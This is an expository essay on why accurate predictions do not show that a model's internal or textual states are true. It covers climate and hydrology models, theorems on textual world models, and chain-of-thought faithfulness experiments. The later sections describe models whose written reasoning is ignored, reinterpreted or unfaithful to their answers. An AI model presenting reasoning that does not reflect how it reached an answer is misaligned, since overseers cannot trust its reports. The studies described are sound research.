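The repair could itself be a compensating error, a possibility that Castillo Brache (2022), in *Fixing High-ECS Models*, raises for changes to cloud schemes generally. The repair has some support because the ice limit was out of date whatever the ice-age temperature had been, and shortening the time steps below 75 seconds barely changed the result. But the repaired model may still be slightly too sensitive. After 500 simulated years its ice-age cooling was 6.7°C, just inside the geological range, but the researchers projected that it would eventually reach about 7.3°C, slightly outside the range. The repair improved the model's match with some satellite measurements of clouds and worsened it with others. Because researchers changed the model to fit the ice age, the ice age is no longer an independent test of it. A later paper, *Is the High ECS in CESM2 Degrading Transient Climate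 Change Projections*, says that the limit may account for part of the high sensitivity.

### Where the rain went

Hydrologists have a similar problem with river models. A typical model calculates a river's flow from the rain that falls on its catchment, the area that drains into it. Modelers usually set the model's parameters, such as how much water the soil can hold, to match a record of the river's flow.

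Suppose a forested catchment receives 1,000 millimeters of rain a year, and 400 flow out in the river. One model has 500 millimeters evaporating and 100 leaking into deep groundwater. Another has 300 evaporating and 300 leaking. Both predict the flow correctly. If the first model is right, the second underestimates evaporation by 200 millimeters and overestimates leakage by the same amount. More years of the same flow would not expose these errors, but felling the forest might. If felling halves evaporation, the first model predicts a flow of 650 millimeters and the second predicts 550.

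The British hydrologist Keith Beven argued that many different sets of parameter values will normally fit a river's record about equally well, a problem he called equifinality. The same can happen with different model structures. In comparisons in the 2000s, models that represented the movement of water through a catchment quite differently often predicted its flow with similar accuracy.

Kirchner (2006), in *Getting the right answers for the right reasons*, warned that models with many adjustable parameters can become "mathematical marionettes" that match the data used to fit them even if their assumptions are unrealistic. He recommended testing models more thoroughly and using as few parameters as possible, so that a model has some chance of failing. This is counterintuitive for anyone who wants an accurate forecast today, because extra parameters usually improve the fit.

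Hydrologists have found many of these errors by checking models against data they were not fitted to. Models that reproduce a river's flow often fail to reproduce the snow cover, groundwater or soil moisture in the same catchment. Such a failure shows that part of the model is wrong, and often roughly which part. It rarely gives the size of every error, because few catchments have measurements everywhere water can go. In the invented example, measuring evaporation would be enough to determine both unknown quantities. With ten unknown quantities, one more measurement would still leave many combinations that fit.

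### A machine without friction

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, reduced the problem to a single parameter. They discuss calibration, the choice of a model's parameters to fit observations. They note that people usually calibrate a model mainly to improve its predictions, though the parameter values may also be of scientific interest.

Their example is a simple machine that turns effort into work. Write *x* for the effort and *β* for the machine's efficiency. The simulator ignores friction, so it predicts an output of *βx*. The real machine has friction. For a worked example, let its true efficiency be 0.65 and its real output be

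*y*(*x*) = 0.65*x* / (1 + *x*/20)

so that it loses a larger share of its output as the effort increases. An experimenter measures the output at efforts of 1, 2, 3 and 4, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1. The straight line that fits best has, on average, a slope of 0.558.

| Effort | Real output | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 1.18 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 1.70 | 1.67 |
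| 4 | 2.17 | 2.23 |
| 10 | 4.33 | 5.58 |

The fitted efficiency is about 14% too low, which partly makes up for the missing friction. At the four efforts measured, the predictions are off by less than 0.07, which is smaller than the typical measurement error. At an effort of 10, where the experimenter has no data, the prediction is 29% too high.

More data of the same kind make the experimenter more confident in the wrong value. With four measurements, the 95% interval for the efficiency runs from about 0.52 to 0.59. With 100 measurements, it narrows to between 0.551 and 0.565. The true value of 0.65 lies outside both. Collecting more data reduces uncertainty from random error, but the interval is calculated as if the simulator were correct, so it doesn't account for friction.

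Averaging 25 measurements at each effort reduces the random error to 0.02, and the fitted line is off by more than three times that at an effort of 4. A careful experimenter would probably notice this and conclude that a straight line is the wrong model, but would still not know the correct efficiency.

The usual remedy, which Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan introduced in 2001, is to add a term for everything the simulator gets wrong. *Inverting Imperfect Model* (2015), a set of slides by O'Hagan, writes the result for the simple machine as

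*z*ᵢ = *βx*ᵢ + *δ*(*x*ᵢ) + *ε*ᵢ

Here *z*ᵢ is a measurement, *ε*ᵢ is its random error, and *δ* is the discrepancy, an unknown function of effort. O'Hagan represents *δ* with a Gaussian process, which assigns probabilities to whole curves, and centers it on zero.

This makes the experimenter less overconfident, but it also means that measurements alone cannot separate the efficiency from the discrepancy, because adding any amount *c* to *β* and subtracting *cx* from *δ*(*x*) leaves the sum unchanged. A general preference for small discrepancies can even favor the wrong answer. In the worked example, the true efficiency requires a discrepancy of −0.43 at an effort of 4, while the wrong value of 0.558 requires only −0.06.

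Knowing how friction behaves rules out some of these combinations. Friction can only reduce the output, so *δ* cannot be positive and *βx* must be at least as large as the real output at every effort. At an effort of 1, the real output is 0.619, so the efficiency must be at least 0.619, which rules out 0.558. If the experimenter also knows that friction takes a negligible share of the output when the effort is very small, then output divided by effort nearly equals the efficiency there. At an effort of 0.1, this ratio is 0.647.

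Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan found that including a model discrepancy term was enough to correct predictions within the range of the data, but recovering the true parameter also required realistic prior knowledge about the discrepancy. Someone who wanted only predictions for efforts between 1 and 4 would therefore not need that knowledge. Similarly, someone could have a reliable forecast from a textual state and still not know whether the text is true.

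### Can modelers trace an error to its source?

The simple machine has one parameter and one missing process, while a climate model has many of both. In 2010 the philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued that a climate model's successes and failures often cannot be traced to particular parts. This is a strong version of the problem Duhem described, because it concerns what scientists can find out in practice as well as what logic allows.

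*Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons* (O'Loughlin, 2023) details the three main parts of Lenhard and Winsberg's argument. First, the components of a climate model interact continuously while it runs, so the overall result is not a sum of separate results. Lenhard and Winsberg call this "fuzzy modularity". Second, modelers add kludges, improvised pieces of code that make the whole model work better at the time but may have no justification of their own. Third, later components come to depend on earlier ones, including kludges, which makes the earlier ones hard to change. As evidence, Lenhard and Winsberg pointed to several large projects comparing climate models that aimed to attribute differences in performance to particular components but had mostly postponed the attempt.

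O'Loughlin has three objections. First, Lenhard and Winsberg admit that researchers traced some errors, which contradicts the claim that tracing them is impossible. Second, their requirement that scientists identify "the extent to which" each component contributes leaves it unclear what would count as success. Third, the projects they cite compared dozens of models that differed in many ways at once, and knowledge of each model was spread across a different group of people. That alone could explain why researchers found so few causes, even if each model's own developers understood it well.

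He also describes cases in which researchers did find a cause. In 1995, Peter Gleckler and colleagues examined 15 models of the atmosphere, some of which implied that the ocean carried heat in the wrong direction across much of the Southern Hemisphere. They suspected that the models' clouds were responsible, so they recalculated the heat transport using observations of how clouds affect radiation, and the direction was then correct. This is stronger evidence than finding that models with poor clouds also had poor heat transport, because the recalculation could have failed to correct the direction. It did not show which part of each model's cloud scheme caused the error.

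CESM2 gives some support to both sides. The ice limit is almost a textbook kludge, since it stayed in the model after the scheme it was written for was replaced, and it distorted the behavior of the new one. Zhu and colleagues still found it by changing one thing at a time, as the climate scientist Stephen Schneider had recommended in 1979.

But their results also show why it is difficult to determine the extent to which each scheme contributes to the error. Restoring all the old cloud schemes lowered the climate sensitivity by 2.4°C. Restoring only the old microphysics lowered it by 1.8°C, and restoring only the old ice-formation scheme lowered it by 2.3°C. These two effects add up to 4.1°C, far more than the 2.4°C from restoring all the schemes, so they cannot be separate contributions. The schemes interact, and changing either one removes much of the same error. The researchers could still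 find and repair a fault without working out exactly how much each scheme contributed, which suggests that Lenhard and Winsberg are right about how entangled the components are but too pessimistic about the consequences.

### Components with agreed meanings

Researchers could trace the error in CESM2 because its old and new cloud schemes calculate the same physical quantities, so they could exchange one scheme for the other. The number of ice crystals per liter of air means the same thing in both schemes, and scientists can compare it with measurements from real clouds. Zhu and colleagues therefore knew that removing the ice limit had created an unrealistic number of crystals, even though the simulated ice-age temperature had improved. A textual state and its reader may lack such shared, measurable quantities.

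Not every parameter has such a clear meaning. O'Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, distinguishes physical parameters from tuning parameters, whose values are chosen mainly to make a model fit. A hydrologist's figure for how much water the soil holds may start as a physical quantity and then be changed during fitting to compensate for errors in the rainfall data. Even so, the equations use the figure in the same way before and after fitting, and anyone can read them to see how.

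Replacing a faulty part of a climate model can make the fit worse if the fault was compensating for another one. Similarly, in the door example, the reinterpreting reader inverts the headlines it receives, so giving it true ones cuts its accuracy from 100% to zero. A climate modeler can check the new part against measurements of the quantity it represents and keep looking for the other fault. Checking the lock would confirm that the new headline is true in English, but it would not show how the reader interprets it, and a reader trained together with its writer has no published equation for the word "locked".

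## What accurate prediction proves about a state: theorems and a test in text games

A climate modeler can read the code to see what a parameter does, but someone studying a trained language model has little to go on besides its predictions. Gao and colleagues tried to prove how much accurate predictions reveal about a state. Their answer depends on what the reader can see besides the state. They compare three designs that each predict a text game's next reply from the record of play and the player's next command.

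In the stateless design, the model reads the history and the command and writes the reply directly. In the leaky design, it writes a state first, but the history stays in view while it predicts, so it can bypass the state. The strictly mediated design uses separate model calls to write the list of facts, update it and write the reply, and only the first call includes the history.

### An empty state and a perfect forecast

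Gao and colleagues prove in Proposition 2 that a leaky model can predict perfectly even when its state contains no information about the history. In their example, the writer produces the same string whatever has happened in the game, and the reader ignores the string and predicts from the history. The reader's forecasts are as good as possible, yet the mutual information between state and history, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, is zero.

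The fixed string can be anything, including "The door is locked" in a game that has no doors. A reader with a bypass can ignore the state without losing accuracy, whereas the reader in the door example had only the state to go on and got 20 fewer answers right out of 100 by ignoring it.

The proposition shows that such a model exists, but it doesn't show that training would produce one. A leaky model might write an informative state because listing the facts first helps it answer. However, its accuracy isn't evidence that it has written one.

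Strict mediation rules out this particular model, because a reader that always receives the same string cannot adjust its forecast to the history.

### Does perfect prediction require a sufficient state?

If a strictly mediated system predicts perfectly, its state is predictively sufficient, meaning that the history adds nothing to the forecast once the state is known (Proposition 1). A reader that receives the same state after two different histories has to make the same forecast for both. If the correct forecasts differ, the reader will get at least one wrong, so a perfect system needs a different state for each history.

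This argument works if the writer always produces the same state from the same history. Gao and colleagues state the result for writers that choose at random, as a language model does when it samples its words, and in that form it is false. As a counterexample, suppose there are two histories, two possible states, *a* and *b*, and two possible outcomes, 1 and 0. The reader predicts 1 with certainty from *a* and 0 with certainty from *b*.

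| History | True chance of outcome 1 | Chance that the writer produces *a* | Chance that it produces *b* | Forecast for outcome 1, averaged over states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3 |

The averaged forecasts are exactly right, but neither state is sufficient. Knowing the history would still improve a forecast made from state *a*, because the true chance of outcome 1 is 0.7 after the first history and 0.3 after the second. If both histories are equally common, outcome 1 follows state *a* in 58% of cases, but the reader assigns it probability 1. The history carries about 0.119 bits of information about the outcome, and the state preserves only 0.019 bits, less than a sixth.

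In effect, the writer tosses a weighted coin and the reader reports how it landed. Over many tosses the reports have the right frequencies, although each one is an overconfident guess. In their proof, Gao and colleagues correctly observe that the writer must produce the two states in different proportions after the two histories. They then conclude that histories sharing a state must require the same forecast, which does not follow.

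There are two ways to repair the result. One is to require a deterministic writer. Write *s*(*h*) for the single state it produces from history *h*, and *r* for the reader's forecast. Averaging over states now involves only one term, so perfect prediction means that

p(*o* | *h*, *a*) = *r*(*o* | *s*(*h*), *a*)

where *a* is again the player's command. Two histories with the same state have the same right-hand side, so they must also have the same true probabilities, and the state is sufficient. Gao and colleagues tested their models with greedy decoding, in which a model always picks the likeliest next word. Their writers were therefore deterministic during the tests, and the repaired result would cover any that predicted perfectly.

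The other repair is to grade each forecast separately, before any averaging. Gao and colleagues do this in Proposition 4. They measure the error of a forecast by its Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) from the true probabilities, which is zero when the two agree and infinite when the forecast rules out something that can happen. Their overall error, *ε*, is the average

*ε* = E[ KL( p(*o* | *h*, *a*) ‖ *r*(*o* | *s*, *a*) ) ]

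over histories, commands and the states that the writer actually produces. The reader in the example has an infinite error, because it keeps ruling out outcomes that then occur. A slightly more cautious reader, which gives outcome 1 a probability of 0.99 from state *a* and 0.01 from state *b*, has an averaged forecast of 0.696 after the first history, which is almost perfect. Its *ε* is still 1.9 bits. The error is zero only if every single forecast is right, and then the state is sufficient even if the writer chooses at random.

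### Splitting the error between writer and reader

Few real systems predict perfectly, so Proposition 4 also covers imperfect ones. It says that the information missing from the state is never greater than *ε*. The proof splits the error into two parts:

*ε* = I(*o*; *h* | *s*, *a*) + E[ KL( p(*o* | *s*, *a*) ‖ *r*(*o* | *s*, *a*) ) ]

The term I(*o*; *h* | *s*, *a*) is the information the history could still add to the forecast once the state is known, so it measures what the writer lost. The remaining term measures how badly the reader uses what the state contains. Neither can be negative, so a small *ε* means that both are small. For the cautious reader in the example, the writer's part is 0.1 bits and the reader's part is 1.8 bits. The best possible reader of those states would forecast 0.58 from *a* and 0.42 from *b*, which would reduce the reader's part to zero and leave only the writer's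 0.1 bits.

The formula divides the error between the writer of the text and its reader, which seems to answer Duhem's question, but a system's score gives only the sum. Separating the two parts requires knowing how often each outcome follows each state, which is hard to estimate when the states are lists or paragraphs that rarely repeat. One could train a new reader on the same states as well as possible, and the remaining error would be an upper limit on the writer's part. Even then, the writer's part measures only lost information, so it would not include the error in a state that is false in a completely regular way.

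Both results also concern only the histories and commands in the data, and only the next reply. Suppose a hidden timer in the game will ring in two turns. A state that leaves out the timer can be sufficient for predicting the next reply, whatever the player does, but not the one after that. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, therefore use a stronger definition, under which the state must predict a whole series of future observations as well as the history does, for any series of actions. Such a state has to distinguish two histories only if they lead to different observations, and they say explicitly that it need not recover the true state of the environment.

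### Relabeled states

The gap between sufficiency and truth follows from a short proof. Take any strictly mediated system, with a writer that produces state *s* from history *h* with probability *w*(*s* | *h*) and a reader that forecasts *r*(*o* | *s*, *a*). Let *σ* be a permutation of the states, that is, a rule that exchanges them one for one. Build a second system as follows. Whenever the old writer would produce *s*, the new writer produces *σ*(*s*). When the new reader receives *σ*(*s*), it makes the forecast that the old reader would have made from *s*. Then, for every history and every command,

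Σ *r*′(*o* | *σ*(*s*), *a*) *w*′(*σ*(*s*) | *h*) = Σ *r*(*o* | *s*, *a*) *w*(*s* | *h*)

where both sums run over all states *s* and the primes mark the new system. The two sums are equal term by term, so the forecasts are identical. If the system also updates its states, the new version can translate each state back, apply the old update and relabel the result. Predictions many steps ahead are then identical too.

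Suppose the permutation swaps "locked" and "unlocked" wherever they occur. If every state in the old system was true about the door, every state in the new one is false about it. A system can therefore have perfect prediction, strict mediation and predictive sufficiency even though its state is always false about the door.

The proof holds for each history separately, so it does not depend on how common each history is. Unusual test cases therefore cannot distinguish the two systems by their predictions any better than ordinary ones can. An exact relabeling would leave the predictions unchanged under any distribution shift, but one learned in training may be exact only for the kinds of states that occurred there.

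Related results often hold only up to relabeling. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) sets out four axioms for an internal state that is consistent with a belief about the environment, and proves that the Bayesian posterior is the coarsest such state "up to measurable relabelling". The proof establishes which histories a state must distinguish, but not which labels it must give them.

Research on concept-based models treats the same permutation as harmless. In these models, one part identifies concepts in an image and an inference layer predicts a label from them. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) defines such a model as having the "intended semantics" when its concepts match the true ones after reordering and a reversible change to each, and its inference layer undoes those changes. A model that recorded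 every locked door as unlocked and then reversed this in its inference layer would qualify.

That definition is sensible for concepts without names. Training without concept labels produces something like numbered slots, so a user has to compare slot 3 with labeled examples to find out what it stands for, and the comparison would reveal the swap. But a sentence already has a meaning, so someone who reads "The door is locked" has no obvious reason to check what "locked" stands for.

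The definition is still stricter than accurate prediction. Suppose a state consists of two yes-or-no facts, which gives four possible states and 24 permutations of them. Eight of these permutations only reorder the facts or flip them individually, and these have the intended semantics. The other 16 mix the two facts together, and Bortolotti and colleagues would class them as joint reasoning shortcuts, their name for models that fit the training data perfectly without the intended semantics. Only the permutation that changes nothing always leaves both facts true when read as English.

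Other joint reasoning shortcuts discard information. In one of their examples, a model has to predict whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd, and the training data include every combination except an even digit followed by an odd one. The model can record only whether each digit is odd (1) or even (0) and subtract the second number from the first. This gives the right answer on all the training data. Unlike a relabeling, though, it fails on new cases, because an even digit followed by an odd one gives −1, which is not a valid answer.

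*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), an introduction to reasoning shortcuts, reports that training a model on labeled concepts can make its concepts accurate without its inference layer learning the correct rules for using them. Similarly, even if a writer is trained to tell the truth, the reader could still not take its text literally.

### The same problem with human preferences

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) had already proved something similar about inferring what people want. They imagine a program that observes a person's behavior and has to infer both the reward function and the planner that together produce it. The reward function records how much the person values each action in each situation. The planner turns the reward function into actions and includes all of the person's biases and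 mistakes. The program is given exactly what the person would do in every situation, so further observation cannot help.

Their first theorem is that any reward function fits the behavior, given a suitable planner. The proof uses a planner that produces the observed behavior regardless of the reward. A person who drinks coffee every morning might hate coffee but have a planner that makes them drink it regardless of their preferences. This planner corresponds to the reader in Proposition 2. It can ignore the reward because the behavior is built into it, much as a leaky reader can ignore the state because it has the history. A strictly mediated reader doesn't have the history, so this theorem carries over only to the leaky design.

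Another of their constructions also carries over to strict mediation. For any planner *p*, −*p* is the planner that treats a reward function *R* the way *p* would treat −*R*. Combining −*p* with −*R* gives the same behavior as combining *p* with *R*, because the two negations cancel. For example, someone who likes coffee and pursues what they like behaves exactly like someone who hates coffee and pursues what they hate. This is a case of the relabeling proof in which the permutation is negation.

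Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest does not help in choosing between such pairs. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only a short extra instruction, so the original pair and the reversed one are about equally complex.

Some absurd pairs are also among the simplest. In one of them, the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward function gives 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for everything else. Any pair that explains the behavior can be used to calculate it, and a few more lines of code turn the behavior into this absurd pair, so no explanation can be much simpler than the absurd one. A sensible pair is probably more complex, because it has to specify the exact strength of every human bias, but this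 is only a conjecture.

The argument's weak point is the meaning of "about equally complex". The difference between two lengths depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that in some contrived language the sensible pair would be the shortest of all. They restrict their results to "reasonable" languages, a term without an accepted definition. Small differences can also matter. If each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, as in the standard way of turning simplicity into probability, a ten-bit difference means odds of about 1,000 to 1. This is less of a problem for the reversed pair, because there is no apparent reason to expect a reward function to be generally shorter to describe than its negative.

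Simplicity favors the literal use of words in a textual state only if the system already knows English. To a program with no language, "locked" and "unlocked" are arbitrary strings, and using them literally is no simpler than swapping them. A model that already knows English would have to learn the swap twice, once as writer and once as reader, so it is more likely to use the words literally. This may well be the main reason textual states are as truthful as they are, but the advantage comes from the model's earlier training, not from its success at prediction. Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for what is needed to infer preferences but cannot be learned from observing behavior. Ordinary English usage has a similar role in interpreting a textual state.

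### Testing the states in two games

Gao and colleagues tested their designs in two text environments. TextWorld generates cooking games in which the player walks between rooms, collects ingredients and follows a recipe. ScienceWorld simulates school science tasks such as boiling a substance or growing a plant. Each environment keeps a complete internal list of facts and shows the player only part of it at a time. The researchers recorded this list for grading and hid it from the models.

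The test uses two F1 scores. F1 combines precision, the share of listed facts that are correct, with recall, the share of correct facts that are listed, and equals 1 only if both are perfect. For observation F1, a rule-based program extracts facts from the predicted reply and the actual reply and compares them. State F1 compares the model's state with the facts that the game needs to generate its next reply.

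The models came from the Qwen family and had 0.5, 4 or 32 billion parameters. The researchers trained the strict design with a form of reinforcement learning they call factorized GRPO. For each training example, the model writes four states, four updates of each state and four replies from each update, which makes 64 replies. The procedure compares each output only with the three others made from the same input, which is the history for a state and the updated state for a reply.

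This gives the writer and the reader separate feedback, which is an advantage over rewarding the whole chain at once. But the writer's feedback depends on how well the current reader can use a state, not on whether the state is true, so a false state would earn as much credit as a true one if this reader made equally accurate predictions from it.

The table shows the results for the most complex replies, which depend on at least four facts in TextWorld and at least 30 in ScienceWorld.

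| Environment and model | Observation F1, leaky | Observation F1, strict | State F1, leaky | State F1, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld, 0.5 billion | 0.402 | 0.397 | 0.170 | 0.221 |
| TextWorld, 4 billion | 0.633 | 0.614 | 0.271 | 0.329 |
| TextWorld, 32 billion | 0.693 | 0.706 | 0.425 | 0.531 |
| ScienceWorld, 0.5 billion | 0.167 | 0.200 | 0.070 | 0.102 |
| ScienceWorld, 4 billion | 0.356 | 0.728 | 0.365 | 0.574 |
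| ScienceWorld, 32 billion | 0.561 | 0.775 | 0.415 | 0.624 |

The TextWorld results are more informative. The leaky and strict models predicted about equally well, with observation scores that differed by at most 0.02, but the strict models' state F1 was 21% to 30% higher. No one could have told from the observation scores alone that the leaky models had worse states. Unlike the empty states in the proof of Proposition 2, the leaky models' states had some content, but they were often too short when the next reply depended on many facts.

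In ScienceWorld the two larger strict models also predict much better, so choosing by observation scores alone would have led to the right design. The leaky model with 4 billion parameters did worse than a stateless model of the same size, which scored 0.562, so something other than the bypass may have gone wrong in its training.

None of this tests Proposition 1 directly, because no model came close to perfect prediction. Proposition 4 allows for errors, but the models' F1 scores can't be used as *ε* in its bound because the models wrote a single reply without giving any probabilities.

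The largest strict model scored 0.706 for its TextWorld replies and 0.531 for its states, but this gap does not show how much the reader compensated for the writer's mistakes, because the two scores measure different things. Suppose that the next reply depends on four facts, and that the state contains all four along with four true facts about other rooms. The reply can be perfect, but state F1 is only 0.67 because half of the listed facts are not needed for this reply. A low state F1 can therefore mean false entries, missing entries or true entries that were not needed yet.

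### What kept the states truthful

The relabeling proof assumes that only predictions count. In these experiments, the writer's instructions also shaped the states. In TextWorld, the writer had instructions to use only about three dozen relations taken from the game, each explained in English. For example, "open(container)" meant that a container was open. The writer also had instructions to include only facts that it had seen or could confidently infer. A model that already knows English and follows such instructions is likely to write many true facts before receiving any reward for prediction. The fairly high state scores are therefore weak evidence that prediction makes states true.

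The researchers also added rewards unrelated to accuracy and measured the effect of each by introducing them one at a time for the 4-billion-parameter model in TextWorld.

| Rewards included | Observation F1, one step ahead | Observation F1, nine steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate replies only | 0.733 | 0.408 |
| Adding valid format | 0.685 | 0.345 |
| Adding support | 0.730 | 0.541 |
| Adding no repetition | 0.729 | 0.562 |
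| Adding necessity | 0.729 | 0.570 |

When the model was rewarded only for accurate replies, its states were largely invalid, meaning that they were not properly formed lists of facts. Its one-step score was still 0.733, compared with 0.729 for the full set of rewards. The standard errors are about 0.03, so these scores are effectively the same, and the invalid states did not measurably lower one-step accuracy. The two versions differed in predictions nine steps ahead, where the model has to work from states it has updated many times itself.

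An invalid state can still be true, since a true sentence in ordinary prose would also break the format. This comparison includes only observation scores, so it does not show how much each reward contributed to the truth of the states.

The support reward is probably the most important one for keeping the state true. It checks whether the facts in the predicted reply also appear in the updated state. A fixed program extracts the facts from both, and it always treats "open" as meaning open. If a reinterpreting pair wrote "closed(fridge)" in the state and predicted a reply in which the fridge was open, the program would find no match and the pair would lose some of its reward. This breaks the symmetry in the relabeling proof by adding a second reader whose interpretation does not change during training. The support reward had only a tenth of the weight on accuracy, but a small reward can decide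 between two systems that predict equally well.

This second reader checks the state against the model's own prediction, not against the game. The accuracy reward favors predictions that match the game's actual reply, so the two rewards together favor true statements about whatever the reply describes. They don't test statements about a room the player left ten turns ago until those statements become relevant again.

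The necessity reward addresses a different kind of compensation by discouraging states full of entries that the reader ignores. The procedure removes one fact at a time from the state, generates the reply again, and counts the fact as necessary if the reply is noticeably worse without it. The reward would not discourage an inverted headline, because a reader that relies on the inversion also does worse when the headline is missing.

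### Free text and a false entry

In their follow-up, Wang and colleagues kept strict mediation but dropped the fixed vocabulary. In ScienceWorld and CEO-Bench (a simulation in which a model runs a company week by week), the writer chooses its own labels and describes each item in free text. It may include inferences, such as a trend in sales. The rewards cover the format and the accuracy of predictions, with a bonus when the model predicts better from the state than from the full history, and none of them resembles the support reward.

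The states remained useful for prediction. When predicting ten weeks ahead in CEO-Bench, the new model scored 81.7 out of 100, compared with 74.8 for the best model that predicted directly from the history. These scores measure only the forecasts, so they do not show whether the free text in the states was true.

In one experiment, the researchers tested the reader by inserting a false entry into the state, about an outside shock costing the company $5,000 a week, and measuring how much the forecasts suffered. A model that repeatedly feeds its updated state back into itself lost 11.1 points on average over ten horizons. The new design, which works out all the changes in a single pass, lost 5.4 points when it had only learned to imitate a stronger model's examples, and 1.7 points after reinforcement learning for prediction. A false entry about something irrelevant to the score had almost no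 effect on any of them.

Wang and colleagues describe this as an improvement in robustness, and for forecasting it surely is. But it makes it harder to infer the truth of a state from accurate forecasts, because the model that predicted best was also the one whose predictions suffered least from a false statement. The fully trained model lost 3.0 points one week ahead and only 0.1 points ten weeks ahead. Taking the entry literally should generally do more damage to the cash forecast at longer horizons, since a loss of $5,000 a week adds up to $50,000 after ten weeks.

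Forecasts ten weeks ahead are less accurate anyway, which may hide some of the damage. The model may also have discounted the entry because it did not resemble the writer's usual text. Under strict mediation, the reader could not have checked the entry against the history, so if it corrected the error, it used the rest of the state or what it had learned in training.

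## Experiments in which a reader ignores or repairs false text

The model that coped best with Wang and colleagues' false entry may have repaired the entry, or may have ignored it because the model could already make the forecast without it.

Other researchers have planted falsehoods in a chain of thought, the working a language model writes out before it answers a question, and checked whether the model still reaches the right answer. Most of these models had no training on false text, so they had no chance to adapt to one writer's errors. A chain of thought is not quite a textual state, because the model usually still has the question when it answers and can bypass the working. But the experimenter knows exactly which statement is false, which is rarely the case with a textual state.

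### Blanking the text

The door example shows how to tell ignoring false text from repairing it. As before, the headline is always false and the log entry is right in 95 cases out of 100. Assume that a reader with no information answers "locked". An experimenter can then remove the headline, or the whole state, and measure how each reader's accuracy changes.

| Reader | Full state | Headline removed | Whole state removed |
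|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Repairing | 95% | 95% | 80% |
| Reinterpreting | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Literal | 0% | 80% | 80% |

Removing the whole state does not affect the ignoring reader, but lowers the repairing reader's score from 95% to 80%. Removing only the headline distinguishes the repairing reader from the reinterpreting reader, which works by inverting the false headline.

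Blanking the text shows whether a reader needs it, but a reader that doesn't need the text may still follow it when it is present. The literal reader in the table scores 80% with no state and 0% with a false one. An experimenter therefore has to test false text as well as missing text, because only a reader that ignores the text gives the same answers in both cases.

Another test makes the falsehood harder to detect. Suppose the repairing reader answers from the headline unless the log entry contradicts it. It still scores 95%, because the log entry contradicts the false headline in 95 cases. If the log entries become too vague to contradict anything, this reader answers from every false headline and its accuracy drops to zero, while the ignoring reader's accuracy stays at 80%.

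### Early experiments with planted mistakes

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested how a model answers when parts of its written reasoning are missing or false. They gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected its reasoning, which averaged about four sentences. In one test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence, or removed it completely, and asked for the answer immediately. In the other, a second model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the original model continued the reasoning from there.

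The last two columns of the table show roughly what share of answers changed, averaged over the places where the researchers cut the reasoning or inserted a mistake.

| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
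| Exam questions (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Easy science questions (ARC) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model could answer almost all of the easy science questions from what it had learned in training, and its answers rarely changed when mistakes in the supplied reasoning conflicted with that knowledge. In algebra, where the model did poorly without reasoning, a mistake changed about half of the answers.

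In all eight sets, mistakes changed more answers than missing text did, so the model was not simply ignoring what it read. Some of this difference may be due to chance, because the model rewrote the rest of its reasoning after each mistake and might have reached a different answer anyway.

If readers ignore text when they already know the answer, more capable readers should ignore it more often. Lanham and colleagues found some evidence of this. In seven of the eight question sets, reasoning first changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of a 175-billion-parameter model. In a separate test with addition problems, reasoning made less difference when the problems were easier.

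In a multiple-choice problem, a reader can reach the correct answer from false reasoning without repairing the error. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. The planted mistake changed 24% to 20%, so the reasoning arrived at 6%, which was not among the options. The model chose 4.67%, but 7.2% is slightly closer to 6%, so a reader that relied entirely on the false reasoning and picked the nearest option would have been right.

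In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) started with correct solutions by GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B to problems with numerical answers. They changed one number in a solution, deleted everything after it and let the same model finish. They varied how easy the error was to detect, and checked by hand that it would lead to a wrong answer if the model carried on from it.

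In one experiment, researchers increased a number by either 1 or 101 and measured the share of correct final answers on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

| Model | Number off by 1 | Number off by 101 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79% | 98% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 68% | 90% |
| Llama 3 70B | 32% | 79% |

The models recovered from the larger error more often than from the smaller one in all four problem sets. A reader that ignored the working would recover equally often from both, so the gap (48 percentage points for Llama 3) is good evidence of repair. The recoveries from the smaller error could come from either ignoring the working or repairing it.

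Recovery also depended on how much evidence the text contained for the right number. On GSM8K, GPT-4 recovered in 95% of cases when the correct value appeared earlier in the text and could be copied, in 79% when the altered number was the result of a new calculation, and in 26% when the wrong result appeared twice.

One of these solutions contains both a repair and a literal reading. Carmen has $100, Samantha has $25 more than Carmen, and Daisy has $50 more than Samantha. The planted error, which appeared twice, gave Samantha $123 instead of $125. GPT-4 used $123 to calculate that Daisy has $173, but then used $125 for Samantha when it added the three amounts, for a total of $398. Using $123 throughout would have given $396, and the right answer is $400.

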